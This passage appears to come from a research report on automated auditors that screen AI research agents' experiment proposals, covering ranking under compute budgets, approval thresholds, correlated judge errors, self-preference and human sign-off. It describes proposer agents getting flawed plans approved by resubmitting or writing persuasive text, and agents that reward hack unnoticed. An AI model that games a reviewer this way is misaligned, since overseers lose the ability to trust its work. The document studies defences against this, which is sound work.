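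The same review cites a test by Luo and colleagues of whether auditors could detect hidden faults in the methods of AI-written papers. Auditors with only the manuscript were right 53.7 per cent of the time, barely better than chance on a balanced set. Those who also had records of the agents' work were right 81.5 per cent of the time. Before a run there are no logs to inspect, but an auditor can still read the starting code, the job's settings and the reports of earlier experiments. Neither SoundnessBench nor Tampered ML includes these materials, so how much they would help an auditor before a run is still unmeasured.

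## Predicting which experiments are worth running

Even if an auditor recognised every flawed plan, a group could still have more sound proposals than it has the compute to run. To choose among them, the group needs to estimate how much each one is likely to improve the model or teach the group. This is separate from soundness. With 16 seeds per arm and a well-tuned baseline, the weighted-loss experiment is sound, but if the registry shows that five similar losses have failed, it will probably produce no gain. Conversely, an experiment whose training text contains the test questions will almost certainly raise the score, but the higher score won't be evidence that the model has improved.

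A system that only predicts scores would rank the contaminated experiment near the top. The auditor should therefore check soundness first and rank only the proposals that pass.

### Ranking proposals under a budget

If a change fails, the group can keep its current model, so a failure costs only the compute. A simple ranking compares the expected gain with the cost:

Expected gain per GPU-hour = (chance of an improvement × size of the improvement) ÷ GPU-hours

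Suppose a group has 1,600 GPU-hours and four sound proposals. The chances and gains are invented.

| Proposal | Chance of an improvement | Gain if it works (points) | GPU-hours | Expected gain (points) | Expected gain per 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss | 30% | 1.0 | 1,600 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Cleaner training text | 40% | 0.5 | 800 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| New learning-rate schedule | 50% | 0.2 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
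| New attention layer | 5% | 3.0 | 400 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

The weighted loss has the largest expected gain of the four experiments but would use the whole budget. The other three together would use the same amount of compute and have a combined expected gain of 0.45 points, provided their gains are additive. The attention layer will probably fail, but it has the highest expected gain per GPU-hour, so the auditor would wrongly put it last if it ranked experiments only by their chance of success.

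The formula leaves out what a group learns from a failure. A clear negative result on the weighted loss might save the group from running ten similar experiments. An experiment is also less valuable when its result is easy to predict. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' research judgement, points out that a researcher who can accurately predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment and can use the compute for one whose outcome is uncertain.

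### A tournament between candidates

An auditor may find it easier to say which of two experiments looks better than to put a percentage on each. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) took this approach after language models proved unreliable at forecasting scores in early trials. Its research preference model is an ordinary language model that uses earlier results in the prompt as evidence. Its weights are unchanged, so despite the name, it doesn't learn from pairs of experiments.

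A preference model added to AIRA-dojo, an agent that improves a machine-learning program by trial and error, chooses which modified program to run. AIRA-dojo takes the program with the highest validation score so far and writes 15 modified versions. The preference model compares these two at a time in a knockout tournament. For each comparison, it reads both versions' plans and code, along with earlier programs from the same search and their scores. AIRA-dojo runs only the winner, records its score and starts again.

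The comparisons can help without being very accurate. If each were right two-thirds of the time, the best of the 15 versions would survive four rounds about one time in five, three times as often as it would be picked at random.

A second version of the preference model runs pilots before the tournament. An agent gets five minutes on a GPU to test simplified versions of the candidates, for example with less data or fewer passes through it. A language model is then given the pilot findings and chooses between the candidates.

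Foster and colleagues measured accuracy with 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier AIRA-dojo runs on 40 other tasks. The two programs in each pair were modifications of the same parent. The correct choice was the one whose branch of the search eventually reached the higher test score.

| How the model chose | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 |
| One frontier model, reading only (range of three) | 64.7–67.4 |
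| Three frontier models and an arbiter, reading only | 69.4 |
| With 5 minutes of pilot runs | 78.5 |
| With 30 minutes of pilot runs | 82.8 |
| With 4 hours of pilot runs | 84.0 |

Running a five-minute pilot helped far more than getting a second and third opinion. Pilots on the full dataset predicted results better than pilots on a sample, and pilots that dropped the learning-rate schedule were less reliable. Shortening the training therefore seems safer than removing parts of the method. However, the correct answers used to score the predictions are slightly biased, because the earlier searches spent more time extending programs with good early scores, which gave those programs more chances to improve.

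The main test used 20 research tasks, with ten runs per task and 24 hours on one GPU for each run. A score of 0 matches the worst agent result and 1 matches the best published result. AIRA-dojo averaged 0.684 by itself, 0.711 with the reading-only preference model and 0.729 with the preference model that used pilots. It reached 0.748 when the researchers ran all 15 candidates at every step and counted only the best one's run against the time limit. The reading-only model therefore achieved about 40 per cent of the gain available from better choices at this step, and the model with pilots achieved about 70 per cent.

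The guided agents matched the unguided agent's 24-hour score after 14.9 hours with reading only and 15.5 hours with pilots, which is 35 to 38 per cent less time. The 14.9 hours excludes the language model's reading time, which was only 40 minutes per 24-hour run. The advantage is less certain when individual runs are compared. A guided run beat an unguided run on the same task about 59 per cent of the time, and the confidence intervals for both guided versions start barely above 50 per cent.

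All the candidates in a tournament also aim to improve the same score. An auditor comparing a proposal about accuracy with one about memory use would first need people to decide how much each goal is worth.

### Forecasts from past results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of two methods did better on most of the benchmarks that a conference paper used to compare them. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of methods and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one method that appeared after the model's training data ended. The system also searches older papers for related evidence and summarises them in full.

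Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4.1 picked the better of two methods 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 52 per cent before fine-tuning. A prediction counted only if the model gave the same answer with the methods in either order, so the 52 per cent figure may slightly understate the original model's ability. When they instead trained the model to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy fell to 48 per cent. The more accurate version gives no reasons, which makes it hard for a proposer to challenge a low ranking or learn from it.

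They also recruited 25 researchers in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs, with five researchers judging each pair. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), and the system was right on 29 (64.4 per cent). The best researcher on each topic, chosen after the results were in, would have got 27 right. The experts clearly found the task hard, but with so few pairs, the system's true accuracy on such questions could plausibly be from 50 to 77 per cent.

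The system was also right on 21 of 33 pairs that each compared an unpublished idea with its baseline. Coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in 12. If most of the new ideas failed, always choosing the baseline might have worked as well, but Wen and colleagues don't report how that rule would have scored.

Newer models do better than chance without special training. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking chose the better of two machine-learning programs in 61.5 per cent of 18,438 comparisons, and GPT-5.1 did so in 58.8 per cent. A rule that always chose the more complex program was right in 50.8 per cent. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models at comparing ideas, but it doesn't establish how much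 they would help a group choose what to run.

A group's own records of past experiments may improve forecasts more than a better model would. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments from nine research setups, which took about 172,000 GPU-hours to run. They asked Claude Opus 5 to forecast the gain from new experiments, with and without records of earlier ones from the same setup. They then scored how well the forecasts ranked the experiments, using rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the results. Across five setups, the records raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77.

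In one setup, which used reinforcement learning to improve a model's programming, Claude had records of only 34 earlier experiments. Its forecasts were off by an average of 4.2 percentage points, but they still helped it choose three experiments out of 16. The best of its three choices fell short of the best available experiment by an average of 0.8 points, compared with 2.2 points without the records and 4.2 points with random choices. So an auditor can rank proposals usefully even when it can't accurately predict how much each will gain.

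In another setup, Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models. The weakest model with records ranked experiments better (0.64) than the strongest model without them (0.62). Raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest added only 0.04. For ranking, a group would probably do better to improve its registry before paying for a larger auditor.

The auditor may not need the proposer's help to forecast results. In *rTaste* (2026), a research agent proposed five low-compute experiments, ranked them, and predicted which would meet a threshold fixed in advance. Its forecasts were more accurate than a base rate. But a fresh copy of the same model, which was given only the starting paper and the registered plans, did about as well, so the agent's reading and search did not measurably improve its forecasts.

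### Critique before the run in AutoScientists

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a system in which agents rank proposals as part of a continuing discussion. A typical team has three analysts and six experiment agents, all running on the same language model. An analyst reads the shared log, looks for directions nobody has tested, and posts a proposal. Other agents can criticise it in a forum before it uses any compute. The analysts order the queue by the effects that similar changes have had so far, moving neglected directions up and directions with consistently small effects down. An experiment agent then claims a proposal, applies the change to the best program so far, and runs the result. Failures go into a list of dead ends that every agent can read.

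On a benchmark that trains a small language model for five minutes per experiment, AutoScientists needed 34 experiments to reach the same error that Autoresearch, a single agent, reached after 65. When both started from a program that AutoScientists had already improved, AutoScientists found seven further improvements in 93 experiments, while Autoresearch found none in 100. AutoScientists used more language-model tokens, so the comparison controls only for experimental compute.

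These results don't show how much the criticism of proposals contributed. Gao and colleagues ran an ablation in which agents couldn't comment on one another's work. The final error on the language-model benchmark rose from 0.9777 to 0.9814 bits per byte, and on a task of predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins in blood plasma, the correlation with measurements fell from 0.873 to 0.714. But this ablation removed comments on results as well as on proposals, so the decline might have come entirely from agents no longer sharing what they had learned from finished experiments. No other ablation isolates the effect of the criticism or of the queue's ordering. To test the criticism alone, Gao and colleagues could block comments on a proposal until its experiment had finished and leave everything else unchanged.

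### Replaying past choices in AgentX-Model

Yang and colleagues tested whether a more sophisticated scheduler would have helped AgentX-Model find good models sooner. They built a replay benchmark from 473 past experiments in six environments. Each experiment is a node in a graph, linked to the experiments it depends on. When a scheduler picks an available experiment, the benchmark returns the recorded result without any retraining and makes available any other experiments that the result unlocks.

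Under fixed rotation, the task type cycles through Composition, Follow-up (twice) and Reproduce, and an agent picks an experiment of that type. A bandit scheduler gives more turns to the types that have recently set new records, but the same agent still picks the experiment. Under joint selection, the agent chooses both the type and the experiment. Yang and colleagues also tried random selection and a greedy rule that favours experiments with the highest-scoring parents.

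In four of the environments, they ran each of the five methods three times, with up to 20 selections per run. The other two environments contain nine experiments in total, and they ran only the random and greedy methods there. The table shows the average of the best AUC found in each run.

| Environment (experiments) | Random | Greedy | Fixed rotation | Bandit | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (348) | 0.7823 | 0.7791 | 0.7807 | 0.7825 | 0.7800 |
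| B (26) | 0.8231 | 0.8231 | 0.8231 | 0.8231 | 0.8231 |
| C (21) | 0.8198 | 0.8198 | 0.8198 | 0.8198 | 0.8198 |
| E (69) | 0.8211 | 0.8209 | 0.8210 | 0.8216 | 0.8210 |

No method consistently beat the others. In environment A, random selection beat fixed rotation, but the best and worst methods differed by only 0.0034, not much more than the usual variation between repeated runs. The bandit's lead also depends heavily on one unusually good run. Environments B and C are so small that 20 selections cover most or all of the experiments.

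The number of selections needed to find the best model is more informative in environment C, where every run eventually found the same one. Joint selection took 10.7 selections on average, fixed rotation 14.7 and random selection 18. Each method had only three runs, with ranges of 7 to 16 for joint selection and 12 to 16 for fixed rotation, so joint selection's advantage could easily be due to chance.

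Random selection probably looks better in this benchmark than it would in practice, because the pool contains only experiments that AgentX-Model had already chosen to run, many of which extend successful models. The benchmark gives a group little reason to build a complicated scheduler when agents already choose the candidates, but it doesn't show that random selection would work well on unreviewed proposals.

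The replay also exposed a weakness in judging each experiment by its own result. Environment A contains 83 Compositions, which become available only after a scheduler has selected all their source experiments. None of the 15 runs selected any, and in the nine runs with an agent, none became available. An experiment with a modest result can be worth running because of the combinations it makes possible, which the formula for expected gain doesn't count.

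### What past results leave out

All these methods rely on experiments that somebody chose to run, and Wen and colleagues' pairs also had to appear in a published paper. A group can test whether its auditor ranks good proposals too low by reserving some compute for sound proposals picked at random from below the cut-off, and recording the forecast before each run. Suppose the auditor gives 20 such proposals a 2 per cent chance each. If those forecasts are right, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in three, so three successes would be strong evidence that the auditor is too pessimistic.

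Past successes can also make familiar ideas look better than they are. Wang and colleagues compared Claude with a simple method that forecasts a result from the most similar earlier experiments. One proposal used a variant of Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Most of the similar changes had worked elsewhere, so the simple method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. But the starting model already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036. Claude had predicted that the change would make the model worse by 0.035, without seeing any records of earlier experiments.

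Language models are biased towards some kinds of ideas. Wen and colleagues checked 289 features that their system might favour, such as being more specialised or more mathematical. On average, the system was right 81 per cent of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature, and 69 per cent when the losing idea did. The lower figure is still better than chance, but it means the system was more likely to wrongly pass over a plain idea with broad uses. A new idea is at a further disadvantage because there are few comparable results, which is a good reason to move neglected directions up the queue, as AutoScientists does.

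Rankings of ideas can also change once people run the experiments. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas about language processing, 19 from experts and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each researcher received a random idea from their preferred topics, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They could change details such as datasets and baselines, but not the core method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote short papers. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews. Other experts had scored the same ideas before anyone carried them out.

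| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures, and the AI ideas lost their lead. It is less clear whether they ended up worse than the human ideas. ResearchStudio-Idea reports that they scored significantly lower. That is true on most measures if every review is treated as independent, but each project had four or five reviews. When those reviews are averaged into one score per idea, the difference isn't significant on any measure.

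The AI ideas came from a model that is now old, and newer models may propose ideas that hold up better. The more lasting problem for an auditor is that experts' scores from before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. A group should therefore rank its proposals again after the pilot runs, before it releases the rest of the budget.

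## When approval can be left to the auditor

An auditor that approves most flawed proposals can still be good enough for experiments that use little compute and would be worth a lot if sound, because the group loses little by running the bad ones. The same auditor could do more harm than good when runs use a lot of compute or a wrong result would mislead other agents. A group has to weigh the auditor's error rates against the value of the experiments and the compute they use to decide which approvals to leave to it.

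### The break-even probability

Suppose that a proposal is sound with probability *p*. Running it costs *C* either way. A sound experiment is worth *V*, whatever its result. A flawed one is worth nothing and does added harm *H*, such as the compute that other agents waste by building on a misleading result. On average, running the proposal gains

*pV* − *C* − (1 − *p*)*H*

Rejecting it gains nothing, so the auditor should approve when this amount is above zero, which means when

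*p* > (*C* + *H*) ÷ (*V* + *H*)

The three amounts need the same unit. A group could express *V* as the most GPU-hours it would spend to get a trustworthy answer. Suppose the weighted-loss experiment uses 1,600 GPU-hours and the group would spend up to 3,200. If a flawed run does no further harm, the experiment is worth running when its chance of being sound exceeds 50 per cent. If a misleading result would also lead other agents to waste 800 GPU-hours, the threshold rises to 2,400 ÷ 4,000, or 60 per cent.

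When the cluster has a queue, *C* should include the value of the experiment that has to wait. The formula doesn't work when *H* could fall on people outside the group, because nobody can sensibly measure a harm such as a leak of medical records in GPU-hours. The risk tiers deal with those proposals before this calculation begins.

### Two prompts and 100 proposals

The mean approval rates that Ho and colleagues measured illustrate the rule. Suppose a group receives 100 proposals of equal cost, half of them sound, and *H* is zero. The result is not a forecast, because the rates are averages over 12 older models and no real auditor matches them exactly.

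| Policy | Sound experiments run | Flawed experiments run | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 50 | 50 | 50*V* − 100*C* |
| Standard prompt | 45.9 | 37 | 45.9*V* − 82.9*C* |
| Strict prompt | 18.1 | About 10 | 18.1*V* − 28.1*C* |
| Run nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Running everything adds 4.1 sound experiments and 17.1 total runs compared with the standard prompt, so it is the best policy when *V* is more than about 4.2*C*. The standard prompt is best when *V* is between about 2.0*C* and 4.2*C*. Below about 2.0*C*, the strict prompt is better than the standard one. But near *V* = 1.5*C*, even the strict prompt produces a slight net loss, and the group would do best to run nothing.

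The ranges are narrow because the verdicts carry little information. Before review, each proposal has a 50 per cent chance of being sound. Approval raises that to 55 per cent under the standard prompt and 65 per cent under the strict prompt. A proposal rejected under the standard prompt still has a 24 per cent chance of being sound, which is enough to justify a run if a sound result is worth five times the cost of the run.

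An auditor's verdict therefore matters only if the break-even probability lies between the chance that a rejected proposal is sound and the chance that an approved one is sound. Outside that range, the group should make the same decision whatever the auditor concludes.

All of these boundaries depend on the share of sound proposals. The table gives the best policy for different values of *V*, still with no added harm.

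| Share of proposals that are sound | Run nothing | Strict prompt | Standard prompt | Run everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 3.2*C* | 3.2*C* to 4.9*C* | 4.9*C* to 13.7*C* | Above 13.7*C* |
| 50% | Below 1.55*C* | 1.55*C* to 2.0*C* | 2.0*C* to 4.2*C* | Above 4.2*C* |
| 80% | Below 1.1*C* | 1.1*C* to 1.2*C* | 1.2*C* to 1.8*C* | Above 1.8*C* |

A group with good proposers hardly needs a filter for soundness, but if its proposers are poor, it needs one even for quite valuable experiments. Any further harm from flawed results raises the value at which running everything, or running anything at all, becomes worthwhile. Suppose half of the proposals are sound and each flawed result leads to additional waste equal to the compute used for its own run (*H* = *C*). Running everything is then best only if a sound experiment is worth more than 7.3*C*, and running nothing is best if it is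 worth less than 2.1*C*.

Some automated reviewers are lenient by design. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) instructs its reviewer to "generally approve" an agent's first proposal and to ask for revision only for problems such as a missing required section or a plan clearly unrelated to the task. The reviewer's main job is to hold the agent to its plan for 60 time steps and refuse almost every request to change direction early. This is reasonable if a typical experiment uses little compute and the system's main problem is agents that give up too soon.

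### When a person's reading pays for itself

The same arithmetic can show when to send a proposal to a person. Researchers also judged 327 of the SoundnessBench proposals, and approved 58 per cent of the sound ones and 8 per cent of the flawed ones. GPT-5.4 approved 56 per cent and 27 per cent. Suppose again that half of 100 proposals are sound and that *V* = 2*C*. The group would then gain about 14*C* from GPT-5.4's approvals and about 25*C* from the researchers'.

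The difference is roughly a tenth of *C* per proposal. For a run of 1,600 GPU-hours, human review would be worth about 160 GPU-hours, which probably cost more than an hour of a researcher's time. For a 10 GPU-hour run, it would be worth only one, so the group should leave the decision to the auditor. If *H* = *C*, the advantage of human review doubles to about a fifth of *C*.

People aren't the better choice at every value of *V*. At *V* = 5*C* and with no added harm, running every plan would gain 150*C*, while running only those the researchers approved would gain about 112*C*, because they rejected 42 per cent of the sound plans.

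### Resubmitting until something passes

These calculations assume that the auditor sees each idea once. An agent can redraft a rejected proposal in minutes and send it back, and each review is another chance for a mistake. If each independent review wrongly approves a flawed proposal with probability *f*, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

With *f* at 20 per cent, five tries succeed 67 per cent of the time.

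In practice, reviews of the same idea aren't fully independent. If an auditor always misses one kind of flaw and always catches the others, resubmission leaves the 20 per cent unchanged. Most cases probably fall between this and full independence, since a language model's verdict can change with the wording of the proposal and with the randomness in its output.

The agents in the quantum laboratory show that proposers can be persistent without intending to wear the reviewer down. Mansouri and colleagues report that 52 of 56 fresh proposals repeated ideas that the principal investigator kept rejecting. After the manager agent excluded those ideas, nine new proposals covered seven directions that no earlier proposal had explored. If all 75 proposals that the principal investigator rejected had been flawed, and it had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly approving each one, it would have had a 53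 per cent chance of approving at least one.

The most useful remedy is to link each new proposal to similar ones that were rejected. When a proposal arrives, the harness searches the registry for rejected proposals with the same question or the same code change, and attaches any matches to the new proposal along with the auditor's objections. The proposer then has to explain what is different. The link should hold even if the title or the agent's name changes. An earlier rejection shouldn't block an idea permanently, because the proposal that the principal investigator finally accepted was a revision of one it had rejected.

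A revision limit caps *k*. With *f* at 20 per cent, stopping after two tries limits the chance of a false approval to 36 per cent. *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill* (2026) describes such limits in a project on spatial statistics. Critique of a draft stopped after three rounds, and the hypothesis then failed a formal gate twice, the most allowed. The managing agent sent the work back to the literature review, which added 15 checked citations, and the project later passed the gate. Returning to the literature can improve a proposal, but the count of attempts should carry over so that the agent can't get two more tries just by reading a few more papers.

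The group can also bring in a fresh reviewer that hasn't followed the exchange. If it replaces the first reviewer, the proposer just gets another chance at a mistaken approval. The harness should instead require both approvals, so that the first reviewer confirms that the proposer has dealt with its objection and the second reads the whole plan anew. If each wrongly approves 20 per cent of flawed proposals and their mistakes are independent, both will approve a flawed proposal 4 per cent of the time, and at least one of five tries will succeed 18 per cent of the time. Requiring both approvals also rejects more sound proposals, since two reviewers who each approve 90 per cent of them would together approve only 81 per cent.

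An agent may also learn to write proposals that sway the auditor, which is another reason to give the auditor the code and settings along with the text.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

The 4 per cent depends on the two reviewers making different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one public leaderboard of 71 models, against 33 per cent for random guesses. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

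Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. If a group upgrades both of its reviewers, the new pair may therefore be more accurate but less independent.

Statisticians can express the loss as an effective number of reviewers. If *n* reviewers' errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, then

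Effective reviewers = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With no correlation, nine reviewers count as nine. With perfect correlation, they count as one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between nine judges, which were models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if they had been independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8 per cent of the time. On two similar datasets, the best single judge was more accurate than the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

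Agreement among judges can be weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time.

Newer models' errors overlap even more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies made little difference. Among six frontier models, the average correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. Adding a second copy of a small judge, trained with a different seed, was equivalent to adding only about a tenth of an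 independent judge.

If the errors of the two reviewers in the resubmission example had a correlation of 0.56, they would both approve a flawed proposal 13 per cent of the time instead of 4 per cent. Over five submissions, the proposal would have an even chance of being approved. None of these studies used experiment proposals, so the correlation between two auditors could be higher or lower.

Hossain and colleagues did find more independence between strong and weak models. The errors of frontier models and those of five small open models had a correlation of only 0.07, and a mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But this independence didn't always improve accuracy. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time on one dataset, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, the figures were 71.3 and 68.0 per cent.

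Two reviewers may differ more if they read different evidence than if they run on different models. One could read the proposal while the other reads only the starting code and job settings and writes down what the experiment will measure. In AgentX-Model, an auditor running on the same model as the proposer caught the wrong prediction output by opening another experiment's files.

Reviewers can also fail by agreeing with one another too readily. Researchers at Stanford built the Virtual Lab, in which one agent acts as principal investigator and others as biologists, chemists and machine-learning specialists. The agents designed 92 small antibodies against new variants of the COVID-19 virus, and several showed promise in laboratory tests. But Kyle Swanson, who co-led the project, told The Stanford Daily that the agents "were too agreeable with each other". Having each reviewer submit its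 verdict before it reads the others' can prevent some of this.

### Models that judge their own work

An auditor that runs on the same model as the proposer might favour proposals because they resemble what it would have written. Researchers call this self-preference and have reported conflicting measurements of it.

Early studies may have exaggerated judges' bias towards their own answers. They counted it as bias when a judge preferred its own wrong answer to another model's right one, but a judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which answer is right, whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated four such studies and replaced the judge's own wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model. The judges often chose that one too. On average, uncertainty about which answer was right accounted for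 89.6 per cent of the self-preference the original methods had measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. But some bias remained. On a set of open-ended requests, for instance, the small model Gemma 2 9B favoured its own inferior answers by 23 percentage points more than it favoured comparable answers from other models.

Two later studies differ on whether hiding the author reduces self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models score selections instead of written text, so that style couldn't reveal the source. Self-preference disappeared when the judge didn't know whose selection it was scoring. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, even when the label was false. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used answers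 to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8 per cent, so hiding the names would have done little to reduce it.

A proposal is written text, so the medical result is probably the better guide. Removing the author's name is easy and stops the label from affecting the review, but the auditor can still recognise the style. When Liu and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 whether a person or an AI had written each of 32 research plans, both were right every time. Human reviewers correctly identified 79 per cent of the AI plans and 72 per cent of the human ones. The AI reviewers mentioned uniform five-phase templates, round timelines and a standard step for reducing risk.

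Recognising a style doesn't have to distort an auditor's verdict on soundness. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1 and human judges scored 36 proposals that people wrote with AI help and 34 that people wrote with one another. GPT-4.1 was more generous than the human judges to both groups, by an average of 0.29 points for the AI-assisted proposals and 0.16 for the others. The extra generosity was greatest for how broadly an idea might apply. On soundness, however, the gap between GPT-4.1's scores and the human scores was smaller for the AI-assisted proposals than for the others. The study tested one older model on a small sample, but it suggests that an auditor should give a verdict on soundness separate from any overall grade.

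### What human sign-off adds

AI companies don't appear to have handed their largest decisions to agents. According to *rTaste*, METR assessed the risks of agents inside four frontier laboratories and saw no sign that any of them depended on agents to choose its research direction or allocate its budget. But human approval protects the group only if the approver has time to read the proposal and is willing to disagree with the auditor.

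*human guided agentic research a research agenda* predicts that human attention will become the scarce resource as agents do more of the research. It describes researchers who already have trouble managing a handful of agents and who fail to notice when those agents reward hack. A person with an hour a day to approve 20 proposals has three minutes for each, and in that time mostly learns whether the proposal is well written.

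Technical correctness is a poor test of an agent's work. Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist at Stanford, reviewed papers for a conference of research by AI agents and found them technically correct but neither interesting nor important. She told Science News that AI's technical skill can "mask poor scientific judgment" (*A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*).

People also tend to defer to a machine's verdict, which psychologists call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists who rated breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82 per cent to below 50 per cent,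 so experience alone doesn't remove the bias. Reading a research plan is a different task, and the effect on sign-off could be weaker or stronger.

Even moderate deference to the auditor would undo much of the benefit of a human check. Suppose the auditor approves 74 per cent of flawed proposals and a person working alone would approve 8 per cent. If the person judged independently, about 6 per cent of flawed proposals would pass both. If the person accepted the auditor's approval half the time and judged independently otherwise, 40 per cent would pass.

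The harness can reduce deference to the auditor by hiding its verdict until the person has recorded their own. Before then, the auditor can still list facts to check, such as the planned number of seeds and the line of code that sets the evaluation data. If the two verdicts differ, the person reads the auditor's reasons and makes the final decision. This takes longer than confirming a recommendation, so the group should reserve it for proposals where human review is worth the time.

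Sign-off also can't fix mistakes made after approval. In a six-week deployment with about 200 proposals, described at a workshop at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, the bottleneck was the quality of execution. One person could just about read that many proposals properly, at about seven per working day, but a group with the same bottleneck would probably gain more by having that person compare the finished code with the approved plans.

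### Measuring your own auditor

Published error rates were measured on other groups' proposals, often with models that have since been replaced. A group can measure its own auditor in four ways, each of which provides information that the others don't.

The group can measure false approvals most directly by planting flaws. As with planted hazards, it adds one flaw to each copy of a sound proposal and submits both versions through the normal queue, so that the auditor can't tell a test from a real proposal. The flaws should be subtle ones that proposers actually produce, such as a baseline with less tuning. The harness must mark the copies so that they can't launch even if the auditor approves them. If an auditor approves 20 out of 100 flawed copies, its true false-approval rate for flaws of that kind is probably between 12 and 28 per cent. The group should repeat the test whenever it changes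 the auditor's model or prompt.

If several reviewers check a proposal, their verdicts should be kept separate. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes the judges share. A second reviewer that misses the same planted flaws as the first increases the cost of the review and adds little else.

To measure false rejections, the group can run a random sample of rejected proposals and have people judge whether each experiment could answer its question. The sample should include only proposals that need little compute and pose little risk, and none that the auditor rejected because of a hazard. The results therefore don't show how often the auditor is wrong about compute-heavy or dangerous experiments.

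*rTaste* sent all 415 experiments that its agents proposed to a separate executor, including the ones they had ranked last. The executor couldn't see the rankings or forecasts, so they couldn't affect how hard it worked on each experiment. Each attempt had at most 45 minutes on one GPU, and all but three produced a usable measurement. A group could run its rejected proposals under the same conditions. It should not count an experiment as a failure just because the hoped-for effect didn't appear, because half of the sound experiments in *rTaste* that missed their success threshold still gave informative evidence about the hypothesis.

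The group can use blind human review to estimate how many approved proposals are flawed. It mixes approved and rejected proposals, removes the auditor's verdicts, and asks people to judge the proposals from the same material the auditor had. At least some proposals should go to two people, because a disagreement between one person and the auditor doesn't show which of them is wrong.

The results of blind review are used to update the decision rule. Suppose an auditor has approved 140 of 200 proposals, and reviewers judge samples from both the approved proposals and the other 60.

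| | Proposals | Share judged sound | Estimated sound | Estimated flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 140 | 70% | 98 | 42 |
| Rejected | 60 | 40% | 24 | 36 |

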